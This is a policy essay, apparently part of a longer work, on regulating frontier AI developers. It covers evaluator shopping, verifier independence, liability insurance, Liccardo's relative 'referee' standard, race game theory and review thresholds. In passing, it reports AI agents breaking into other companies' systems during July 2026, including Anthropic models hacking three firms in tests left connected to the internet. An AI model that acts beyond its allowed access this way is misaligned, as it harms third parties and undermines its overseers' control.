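The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that put new duties on developers in this area. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples. The California and Connecticut verification schemes might survive, because neither requires developers to do anything.

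Legislators face an awkward choice over how much a firm should gain from a certificate. A trailing firm in a hurry won't apply if the benefit is small, but if the certificate brings immunity, the firm has a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. Anthropic's framework says compliance with federal rules should not bring immunity or even a presumption that the developer was careful. Making verification compulsory brings in reluctant firms, but they can still look for a lenient verifier.

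### Evaluator shopping

Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping", which means choosing the evaluator that will ask the least and judge most generously. It can happen even if every verifier is honest, because honest verifiers disagree. The FRONTIER Act's standard leaves particular room for disagreement, because a verifier must weigh a model's benefits against the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

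Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five verifiers has an independent 20% chance of missing it. If the government picks the verifier at random, the flaw goes undetected 20% of the time. If the developer picks, and can find out in advance who would miss the flaw, perhaps from their past reports and sales pitches, it goes undetected whenever at least one of the five would miss it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With only two verifiers, it would be 36%. So when developers choose, licensing more verifiers can weaken inspections.

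A trailing firm has the most to gain from hiring a lenient verifier. In the months-behind example, suppose a lenient verifier finishes a month sooner than a strict one but misses a flaw that has a 10% chance of making a win worthless. If a firm six months behind hires the lenient verifier instead of the strict one, its expected share of the prize rises from 11.9% to 14.3%. If the leader does so, its expected share falls from 88.1% to 82.0%.

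But a leader may get gentle treatment without shopping for it. Few companies are large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so each verifier might depend on one or two clients, and the leader would be among the most valuable. Imagine a verifier that finds a problem its client would need a month to fix. These numbers are invented:

- If the verifier reports the problem, there is a 50% chance that it loses a client worth $20 million in future profits. Honesty costs it $10 million on average.
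- If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that the problem causes an accident and the government takes away its licence, which is worth $100 million. Silence costs it $5 million on average.

California's law bars verifiers from accepting payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still hire a different verifier the following year. A verifier that cared only about money would therefore keep quiet about safety problems it found.

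### An experiment with factory inspectors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants and published the results in 2013. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent technicians then repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the assigned auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

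Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution.

This is strong evidence that inspectors become more honest when the companies they inspect don't choose and pay them. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show, for example, how well random assignment would work without the repeat measurements. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. If two technicians get very different readings from the same chimney, at least one is wrong, whereas two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about a model.

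### Taking the choice away from developers

Random assignment deals most directly with shopping. In the invented example, a developer that couldn't replace its verifier couldn't punish it for a critical report, so the verifier would lose no business by being honest. Anthropic's framework suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. A new evaluator needs time to learn how a company works, so each assignment should probably last a few years. It shouldn't be renewable at the developer's request, or the verifier would again have a reason to please its client.

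Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, which pays the verifiers. This does little by itself, because developers who still choose their verifiers also decide which ones get paid. It works better with random assignment. Without the fund, even a randomly assigned verifier would have to negotiate its fee with the company it inspects. The industry could still try to keep the fund short of money, so government should set the contributions.

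Anthropic also suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning. Ratings would help careful companies choose well, but a company in a hurry could use them to find a weak evaluator, so ratings are most useful if a low score excludes an evaluator from the work. An evaluator's public report may leave out its most important evidence for security reasons, so the raters need to see the full version.

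Cooling-off periods stop inspectors from going straight to work for a company they have just inspected. A 2025 version of California's AB 1405, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, set the period at 12 months. The bill has since become law and creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. A cooling-off period removes one reason for inspectors to go easy on a client, but it also makes the job less attractive in a field with few experts. A year is reasonable for the people who lead an inspection, and a much longer ban could leave verifiers unable to recruit.

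Government could also do some of the testing. Anthropic thinks a government evaluator might eventually replace private ones. Meanwhile, even occasional government tests would help, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. If second inspections in the invented example raised the chance of losing the licence from 5% to more than 10%, honesty would become the cheaper choice. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment to check an earlier one, and the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether verifiers were independent.

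The bill doesn't require random assignment or pooled funding, although it does require the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest. It also requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good incentive to report problems, though a nervous verifier might list every conceivable one to protect itself.

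The best package would combine random assignment for a fixed term, payment from a common fund and surprise government checks, because this resembles the package that worked in Gujarat. Ratings and cooling-off periods are useful additions.

### Putting the inspector's own money at risk

The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, companies might refuse to work as verifiers, since one accident could ruin them. But under the Act, a verifier that was merely careless would have little to lose except its licence.

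LawAI prefers the opposite approach, in which developers must buy liability insurance. The insurer would inspect the developer before deciding whether to cover it and what to charge. If the verifier in the invented example were an insurer that would have to pay out $1 billion after the accident, keeping quiet would cost it another $50 million on average, far more than it would lose by annoying its client. A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

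Insurance can also reduce the harm that firms do to one another. LawAI gives the example of a homeowner who doesn't make a house fire-resistant because much of the benefit would go to the neighbours. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from protecting every house, so it has more reason to require fire-resistance. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. If developers shared liability for one another's disasters, they might set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large American law firms have done. A leader would then lose money if a trailing firm caused a disaster, so it would want to make sure the trailing firm was careful. The mutual's own staff would have to do the inspections, since developers won't show their secrets to rivals.

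One objection is that insurers don't know enough to set a price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never built the means to verify their customers' precautions. CSIS is mainly discussing the many businesses that use AI, but there are only a handful of developers, and a law could give insurers full access to them. That would solve part of the problem, though insurers would still lack a record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk of another.

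Insurers seem to share this worry. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If insurers refuse to cover frontier developers, compulsory insurance would in effect ban those developers from operating. Insurers can also underprice the risk of a rare disaster for years. AIG did this with mortgage investments before 2008, and the US government had to rescue it.

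The more serious objection is that an AI disaster could cost more than any insurer can pay. If the accident in the example did $100 billion of harm, the insurer would still lose only $1 billion. It would then have reason to spend only up to $50 million on preventing the accident, even though the expected harm was $5 billion.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests using catastrophe bonds to increase the money available to cover losses. Buyers of these bonds receive regular payments but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover to be licensed. But investors would need someone to tell them how risky each bond was, and if the developer chose and paid that adviser, the original conflict of interest would return.

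Trout (2024) would have government provide the insurance and charge each developer according to its risk. Developers of models above a certain level of computing power would have to take part. A government can pay far more than an insurer, but Trout accepts that even governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster. Political pressure might also keep the price too low.

Insurance is therefore a promising addition for accidents that cost up to a few billion dollars, such as a serious cyberattack. For anything much larger, a referee would still need the power to stop a model before release, because no payment afterwards could make up for the harm.

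### Whether public inspectors do any better

Developers might try to influence the whole system as well as their own verifiers. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, said it was one of a handful of organisations qualified to become a certifier under the bill's first draft. Under that draft, each certifier would have audited its own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plan. Fathom's interest in the bill doesn't make the idea bad, but these rules were a poor guard against regulatory capture.

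The final law has a state agency set the criteria for independence. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology better than almost anyone, but they work for companies that the verifiers will inspect.

Supporters of private verification can fairly reply that companies capture public agencies too. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff is one example. In another, the US Interior Department's inspector general found in 2010 that a government inspector had inspected an offshore oil company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with the company.

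These cases show that public inspectors need safeguards as well. They are weaker evidence for using private verifiers, because a government agency still has to license and supervise those verifiers, and a developer can try to influence both its verifier and the agency. An advantage of private verification is that several organisations do the same kind of work, so the supervisor can compare them and notice when one is unusually lenient. The supervisor needs enough engineers of its own to make that comparison, even if private companies do most of the inspecting.

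### Signs that an inspector has gone soft

A verifier may report few problems simply because its clients are careful. A supervisor should order a second inspection if several of these signs appear together:

- Test results cluster just on the acceptable side of the limit, as they did in Gujarat.
- Developers switch to this verifier after another one criticises them, especially shortly before a release.
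- Outsiders discover accidents before the verifier does, much as Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI did.
- The verifier had only a few days, or the developer withheld records, yet the report mentions no limits on the inspection.
- The same recommendation appears in report after report, and the verifier keeps accepting the developer's promises to act on it.
- One client provides most of the verifier's income, or its senior staff keep leaving to work for companies they inspected.
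- An insurer charges a developer the same premium even though its models have become much more capable and its safeguards haven't improved.

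## Setting the standard by the safest competitor

An agency or a private verifier has to decide how safe a model must be. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks nobody understands AI well enough to write that standard yet. His May 2026 proposal would instead compare developers with one another.

### How the proposal would work

In Liccardo's terms, a regulator fixes safety rules in advance and keeps out products that break them, while a referee identifies the safest existing products and makes them the standard for everyone. This relative standard rises as the best competitors improve.

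CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would be the referee. It would determine the industry's best current practices for each category of risk, such as cybersecurity or privacy, and identify the frontier models that meet them. Those models would qualify for a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability under state law for that kind of risk. As developers found better practices, CAISI would raise the standard.

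The shield is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption normally benefits every company, but here each model would have to qualify for it separately in each category. If a model met the standard for cybersecurity but not for privacy, its developer could still face state privacy claims. Banks, drug makers and other companies that use AI would still answer to their existing regulators.

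Liccardo wrote on 22 May that he was introducing a bill, but gave no number. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated to 3 August, doesn't include it. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists a Liccardo bill on training workers for an AI economy, and *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists one he co-sponsored on labelling AI-generated content, but neither roundup mentions a referee bill. Liccardo's article is therefore the best guide to the design, though it leaves out important details, including how long a shield would last and whether "liability" means fines from state regulators, lawsuits by injured people, or both.

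### What the shield is worth

Liccardo describes developers struggling with potentially conflicting safety laws from 50 states. The problem is smaller so far for catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers three states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois), and all three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Lawsuits may matter more. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over child safety, and Tech Policy Press reports that the company and Altman could face billions of dollars in damages or penalties. OpenAI has also supported a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Developers evidently value such protection, but protection from state law would not cover federal claims, such as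 the copyright claims Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

Congress could also make the shield useless as a reward by giving every developer the same protection. A House draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that CAISI would write voluntary standards. A developer could ignore those standards and still escape the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

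### The theory of yardstick competition

The economist Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) shows how a regulator can use one firm to judge another. His regulator oversees several similar monopolies, each serving its own area. The regulator doesn't know how cheaply they could operate, and a firm that admits it could cut costs may have to lower its prices.

Shleifer's solution is to let each firm charge the average cost of the *other* firms. Suppose three firms have costs of $10, $9 and $8 per unit. The $10 firm may charge only $8.50, so it loses money until it becomes more efficient. The $8 firm may charge $9.50 and keeps the extra $1.50. Cutting its own costs doesn't lower the price a firm may charge, so each firm has a reason to cut them as far as is worthwhile. The regulator only has to observe costs and doesn't need to know in advance how low they could go.

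A safety referee would gain the same advantage. Under a fixed rule, government has to know what developers could achieve, and the rule goes out of date if nobody revises it. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would set a fixed rule. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors use them, provided the developers publish certain documents. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains that a developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly or by failing to update the documents within 30 days of a new version or newly discovered flaw. A developer would know exactly what it must do but would get no further reward for doing more, whereas under Liccardo's plan it would have to keep up with its rivals.

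The theory doesn't fit AI perfectly, however. Shleifer's most efficient firm earns more from every further saving, whereas the safest AI developer already has its shield and doesn't get a bigger one by improving. Its main reward for raising the standard is that rivals may lose their shields. Liccardo is counting on this, since he lists "crushing their competitors" among developers' basic motives. But Shleifer's firms served separate areas and gained no customers from each other's failures. AI developers do gain customers when rivals fail, so the leader has a reason to push for a standard that is expensive for rivals to meet, whether or not it makes models safer.

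US law already uses relative standards in other industries. Since 1990, the Clean Air Act has required limits on toxic pollution from existing plants to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12%. In industries with fewer than 30 plants, the average is based on the cleanest five. There are so few frontier AI developers that the safest five would include most of the industry, and one unusually good or bad company could move the standard a long way.

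### Who would bother to earn it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shield is worth $200 million a year. A close follower, whose safety practices are nearly as good as the best, would have to spend $120 million to meet the standard. A distant follower, whose safety practices are far behind but whose models could still be among the most capable, would have to spend $400 million.

If the shield lasts one year, the close follower gains $80 million by complying. The distant follower would get the same reward, but it has further to go and would lose $200 million by complying, so it does nothing. Going halfway would earn it no reward.

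A longer shield would help. If CAISI guaranteed it for three years, the distant follower would receive $600 million of protection for $400 million. But the company could then keep its shield in the third year with practices three years out of date. A one-year shield that the company could renew might work almost as well. If keeping up with the bar cost $50 million a year after the first year, the company would be $100 million ahead after three years, but it would have to trust that the bar wouldn't suddenly become much more expensive to meet.

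Partial credit is harder to get right. Suppose the distant follower can get halfway to the standard for only $60 million, because the first improvements are the cheapest, and CAISI offers half the shield, worth $100 million, to any company that gets that far. The distant follower now gains $40 million by improving. But the close follower is already past the halfway mark, so it gets the same $100 million for doing nothing. Meeting the full standard would leave it with only $80 million, so it doesn't improve further. To get both companies to improve, the partial credit has to be worth between $60 million and $80 million, and a government that doesn't know their costs could easily miss that range.

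Liccardo's separate risk categories are a kind of partial credit. A developer could earn the shields that cost it least and leave the expensive categories, which might include biological weapons, until last.

A minimum floor with penalties avoids the problem. If the floor is at the halfway mark, any penalty above $60 million makes the distant follower reach it, as long as the referee always enforces the penalty. The close follower is already above the floor and keeps its full incentive to finish. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation fined at the maximum of $1 million per day would pass $60 million in about two months. Anthropic would make penalties rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, so that rich companies can't treat them as a modest fee.

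| Design | Close follower | Distant follower |
|---|---|---|
| One-year shield | Reaches the bar and gains $80 million | Does nothing |
| Guaranteed three-year shield | Reaches the bar and gains $480 million | Reaches the bar and gains $200 million |
| One-year shield, with $100 million of credit for getting halfway | Stops where it is and gains $100 million | Gets halfway and gains $40 million |
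| One-year shield, with $70 million of credit for getting halfway | Reaches the bar and gains $80 million | Gets halfway and gains $10 million |
| One-year shield and a floor at the halfway mark, with a $100 million penalty that the referee always enforces | Reaches the bar and gains $80 million | Reaches the floor at a cost of $60 million |

Combining the floor with a one-year shield looks best, because it works over a wide range of penalties and doesn't protect old practices for years. It brings back a fixed rule, which Liccardo wanted to avoid, but writing a rule that only catches the worst conduct takes much less knowledge than defining how safe the best model should be.

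### When the safest developer is still unsafe

A purely relative standard would give the shield to the safest company even if the whole industry were unsafe. This could easily have happened in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems that month, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar accident. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

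Anthropic had just come first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, with a C+. If CAISI had treated its practices as the best in cybersecurity, the shield might have protected it against state claims from the companies its models hacked.

The Clean Air Act deals with this by adding an absolute check. Within eight years of setting a standard, the Environmental Protection Agency must examine the danger that remains and tighten the limits if people still need more protection. An AI referee would have to do this much sooner. It would also need the power to decide that no developer qualifies, even if it can't say exactly how safe a model should be. One workable rule would suspend the shield in any category where the best developer had recently had a serious accident, until CAISI understood the cause.

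CAISI could also build the standard from several companies' best practices, such as one developer's security and another's monitoring. Liccardo's wording seems to allow this. The standard might then be higher than any single company had reached.

### Why developers might leave the bar alone

Once the leading developers all have shields, they may find it cheaper to stop improving. Suppose two evenly matched companies each have a shield, and company A can raise the standard by spending $50 million. Company B then loses its shield until it catches up, and A takes business from B at a rate of $90 million a year. If B takes a year to catch up, A comes out $40 million ahead. If B takes only six months, A wins $45 million of business and loses $5 million overall.

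Fast imitation helps safety by spreading improvements, but in this example it also removes the reason to make them. Each company can see that it never gains by raising the standard, so they can all hold back without a secret agreement like the one the Justice Department alleged among carmakers in 1969. Antitrust law does little about rivals that reach this conclusion separately.

A referee could give any developer that raises the safety standard an extra year of protection, worth up to $200 million if that developer later fell behind. The referee could also count good practices from universities and government laboratories when setting the standard, so that it could rise even if the companies made no improvements.

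### Secret and patented methods

CAISI can't easily require other developers to match a method that its inventor keeps secret, because it would have to either give away the inventor's work or hold rivals to a standard they can't see. If the leader patents the method instead, the government's standard would earn the leader money. In the example, the leader could charge the close follower up to $80 million before the shield stopped being worth having.

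It would help to define the standard by results, such as how often attackers get past a safeguard, and let each company find its own way to achieve them. If CAISI can't measure a practice this way, it could refuse to count the practice toward the standard unless its owner agreed to license it at a reasonable price. That would reduce the reward for inventing safety practices, but it would let them protect other companies' customers too.

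The RISE Act has a useful rule on secrecy. Under the text on congress.wiki, developers could remove trade secrets from one of the required documents only if those secrets had nothing to do with the product's safety. Anthropic would let developers remove trade secrets from public documents more generally, if they noted what kind of information they had removed. A company that wants protection from lawsuits should probably accept the RISE Act's stricter rule, at least for what it shows the referee.

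### Unreliable tests

Liccardo says model testing is too unreliable to support traditional regulation, but his referee would still have to judge which models had achieved the best practices. Comparing models does remove some errors, because a test that misses the same danger in every model will make them all look too safe but may still rank them correctly.

Errors that differ from model to model are a bigger problem. Suppose four equally safe models each deserve a score of 70, but their test results vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the four results will average about 75, and that becomes the bar. Another equally safe model then has only a 16% chance of reaching 75 on a new test, or 58% if its developer can test it five times and keep the best result. Among equally safe models, the shield would therefore go to those whose developers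 were lucky or tested repeatedly.

CAISI could limit retests, average several results and set the passing score somewhat below the top score. If the passing score were 65, a model whose true score is 70 would pass 84% of the time. But a model whose true score is 65 would pass half the time, so some less safe models would also get the shield.

CAISI would need staff to compare every leading model in every category, and to repeat the comparisons as practices improved. The House draft would give it $100 million, according to Axios, while another House bill would provide $10 million, according to the advocacy group ARI. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so $10 million would pay for about ten of them for a year.

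### Politics and the choice of winners

An official who wanted to punish a developer could find a reason to rate its model just below the standard. Liccardo asks for barriers against political influence, "particularly under this administration." As an example of government inconsistency, he notes that the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency was installing it on classified networks.

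Making CAISI an independent agency would do little to protect it from presidential pressure, because the president can now dismiss the heads of such agencies. The Supreme Court upheld that power for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. CAISI is even more exposed to that pressure as an office inside the Commerce Department.

Open procedures would offer better protection. CAISI could announce its criteria before testing, apply them to every model and publish the reasons for its verdicts, leaving out any details that would be dangerous to release. A developer could then ask a court to compare its treatment with a rival's. The judge could see that two companies with the same results had received different verdicts, even without being able to tell whether a model was safe.

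### Whether safety should buy immunity

Anthropic holds that following federal rules should not give companies immunity from state liability, which is incompatible with the reward at the centre of Liccardo's plan. Under Anthropic's framework, Congress would override state law only after enacting a rigorous federal system, and then only on specific matters such as testing for catastrophic risks. People could still bring claims under other state laws.

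Anthropic might well win the shield, which makes its opposition to the shield more convincing. But Lau and colleagues report that it has also backed successively stronger state bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and a careful company may be happy for its rivals to remain subject to strict state laws.

The best argument for a liability shield is that a developer can follow the best known practices and still lose an unpredictable lawsuit. Protecting such developers rewards safety work that customers can't see. And liability is a weak deterrent for the largest disasters anyway.

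For smaller accidents, though, the shield removes a reason to go beyond the bar. Suppose a developer that already meets the bar could spend another $10 million to prevent harm that would cost other people $30 million on average. It would spend the money if it had to compensate them, but with a shield it saves $10 million by leaving the danger in place. Injured people would also go without compensation.

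Congress could separate the two kinds of liability. A developer that met the standard might be exempt from duplicate state reporting rules and the fines for breaking them, while injured people would keep their right to sue. This would keep both the part of Liccardo's idea that deals with conflicting state laws and most of what Anthropic wants to protect.

The compromise weakens the incentive to comply. If half the shield's value came from protection against lawsuits, the smaller shield would be worth only $100 million a year, and the close follower would no longer spend $120 million in one year to earn it. Government could make up the difference by buying AI only from developers that meet the standard. If federal contracts brought the close follower more than $20 million a year in profit, complying would be worthwhile again.

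## Keeping the rules from being too heavy or too early

Any of these referees could make a rule that is heavy-handed or precipitous. A heavy-handed rule is so broad or strict that the benefits lost outweigh the harm prevented. A precipitous rule comes before anyone knows enough about the risk to apply it well, or has the means to do so. Narrowing a rule makes it less heavy-handed but doesn't help if nobody knows what to test for, and delaying a rule that covers harmless models doesn't make it any narrower.

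### When risk-taking is worth allowing

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) argues that a referee should sometimes leave risk-takers alone. Its model resembles the £2 race experiment, which Han also helped to run. In each round, two firms choose whether to follow safety precautions. Precautions cost money and hold a firm to a speed of 1, while a firm that ignores them moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a large prize, and firms that tie share it. A firm that always ignores precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings.

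The model uses evolutionary game theory, so its firms tend to copy practices that have earned other firms more instead of calculating their best move. A practice can therefore spread even if everyone would be better off without it.

When the prize is large and close, it outweighs the cost of precautions and any earnings along the way, which leaves two comparisons:

- If both firms are careful, they share the prize. If both are careless, they share it s times as fast, which the model counts as s times the benefit, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Care is better for the pair when s × (1 − p) is less than 1, or p > 1 − 1/s.
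- A careful firm gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless firm gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, in both cases multiplied by s × (1 − p). If the two kinds of rival are equally common, care earns more, and so spreads, when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If ignoring precautions makes a firm 50% faster, the limits are 33% and 78%.

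| Chance that a careless firm loses everything | What firms do without a referee | What is best for the firms together | Effect of enforcing care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore precautions | Ignore precautions | Suppresses useful risk-taking |
| 33% to 78% | Ignore precautions | Follow precautions | Helps |
| Above 78% | Follow precautions | Follow precautions | Changes little |

Adding firms widens the middle zone, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless firm that wins. With five firms, the upper limit rises from 78% to about 94% by the same comparison. If the prize is very far off, firms depend on what they earn each round and most of them are careful, so at some low levels of risk Han and colleagues would have a referee encourage more risk-taking. The heads of AI companies talk about AGI arriving within a few years, so the short race is probably the better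 guide.

The model tolerates a 33% chance of disaster because it counts only the racers' own gains and losses. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback hurts the other racers, which left the zones of the short race unchanged, but that version still leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. If each setback also did outsiders nine times as much harm as it did the firm, the lower limit would fall from 33% to 3.3%. So the model is a good argument against policing shortcuts that mostly endanger the company taking them, but not against rules on biological weapons.

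### Promises that a firm can decline

A referee could avoid over-regulation by punishing careless firms only in the middle zone, but it would have to know the risk and the speed gain in advance. Misjudging them would do less harm if the referee rewarded careful firms instead. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that punishment can suppress useful innovation where the risk is low, while rewards don't have this drawback.

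Another way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only broken promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two firms that can promise before the race to take precautions. The promise binds only if both make it. A firm that promises and then cheats loses speed because its rival or an outside institution punishes it. In one case, punishment cuts the cheating firm's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and slows the rival that imposes it by 0.3.

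A firm that declines to promise to be careful faces no punishment. But firms that were willing to promise stop being careful when they meet one that isn't, so that firm can't exploit their caution. Where the risk is low, most firms decline to promise and accept the risk. In much of the middle zone, firms that promise, keep their word and punish cheats do best. Where the risk is high, firms are careful without promising anything. The referee gets a good result in all three zones without having to know which one applies.

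The promises do need effective penalties. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some firms promise and then cheat. The White House Accord, which sets no penalties, offers even less protection. Anthropic suggests a simple penalty, a fine for intentionally false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company could still choose much of what it promises, but it would risk a fine if it lied about keeping those promises.

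Letting firms decline safety commitments is harder to defend when people outside the company would be harmed. If one developer refuses to guard against biological misuse, the public gains nothing when a second developer drops its safeguards in response. Voluntary commitments suit risks that fall mainly on the company itself, or precautions that go beyond a mandatory minimum.

### How much harm a review has to prevent

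Suppose a referee is considering a 30-day review of every new frontier model. Each delay costs society $500 million in lost benefit, and the review would catch half of all disasters, each of which would do $50 billion of damage. If a model has probability p of causing a disaster, the review saves an average of p × 50% × $50 billion, or p × $25 billion. This is more than the $500 million cost of the delay when p is above 2%. These numbers are all invented, and changing any of the inputs would change the 2% threshold.

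| Change to the example | The review pays if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The delay costs $250 million | 1% |
| The delay costs $1 billion | 4% |
| The review catches 80% of disasters | 1.25% |
| The review catches 10% of disasters | 10% |
| A disaster does $500 billion of damage | 0.2% |
| A disaster does $5 billion of damage | 20% |

A review can pass this test and still be too long. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted the White House to cut its planned early-access period from 90 days to 14, and that the White House settled on 30. Suppose each day of delay costs the same, the chance of disaster is 3%, and each extra day of review helps less than the one before.

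| Length of review | Share of disasters caught | Average saving per model | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 40% | $600 million | $233 million | $367 million |
| 30 days | 50% | $750 million | $500 million | $250 million |
| 90 days | 60% | $900 million | $1,500 million | −$600 million |

The 30-day review is worthwhile, but the 14-day one is better. The extra 16 days cost $267 million and catch another tenth of disasters, so they are worth adding only if the chance of disaster is above 5.3%. A referee should therefore ask whether the last week of a review catches enough to justify its cost, as well as whether the whole review is worthwhile.

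Reviews also delay some safe models by mistake. If one in 20 had to wait a further six months, the average cost would rise by about $150 million and the break-even chance would rise from 2% to about 2.6%.

Developers will tend to overstate the harm from delay. If customers switch to a rival's equally good model during the review, the developer loses revenue but the public loses little. The relevant loss is the benefit that nobody receives in the meantime, such as a medical discovery that comes a month late.

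Nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so one person may put it at 1% and another at 10%. The calculation can help them find a rule they both accept, even though it won't settle their disagreement. If a faster review caught just as many disasters but cost only $100 million, it would be worth its cost at any chance of disaster above 0.4%, so both should support it.

Choosing the right models to review can help even more. Suppose only one model in ten has a dangerous ability, which gives it a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the other nine are harmless. Reviewing all ten costs $5 billion and saves $2.5 billion on average. Reviewing only the dangerous one saves the same amount for $500 million, but someone has to know which one it is.

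### Choosing which companies and dangers to cover

Anthropic's framework covers only large developers: those that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university or a small software company would have no obligations under it. The thresholds are crude, but a company can tell in advance whether it is covered, and officials can't easily stretch them to reach a company they dislike.

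The framework also limits the dangers to four: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A referee with this list couldn't delay a model over the risk that it might copy an artist's style. Long lists can also misdirect effort. Amodei writes that under Anthropic's own voluntary policy, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort (a figure of speech, not a measurement), while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

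Under the option Anthropic calls "cabined discretion," the agency may act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger. If the agency also has to go to court, a company has two protections against an unfair official. But the agency may be unable to act when its own engineers spot a danger that the developer and the evaluator both missed. Letting the agency order a second evaluation would fix most of this, because it could then act on the new finding.

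### Trailing firms below the threshold

A threshold based on company size can miss the firms people worry about in a race. A start-up with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget would fall outside Anthropic's rules, however capable its model was.

The limit on computing power has a similar gap. DeepSeek's R1, which failed Cisco's test of its safeguards, was built on a base model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

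The gap grows as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today, and that amount halves every six months. The leader is well above the threshold when it builds the first such model. A firm 18 months behind needs only 5 × 10²⁴ operations to match it, so the rule doesn't apply to that firm. Anthropic suggests it may make sense to add a threshold based on what models can do.

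President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, already takes that approach. It asks officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count. A small company's model could qualify. But because the threshold is secret, developers can't check for themselves whether their models meet it, and the test covers only hacking.

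Combining the two methods would work better than using either alone. Any developer above a low limit, perhaps a tenth of Anthropic's, could run a short standard test for the four dangers, and only models that scored above a set level would need a full review. The test would take a start-up with a harmless model a few days, and it would still catch a trailing firm with a dangerous one.

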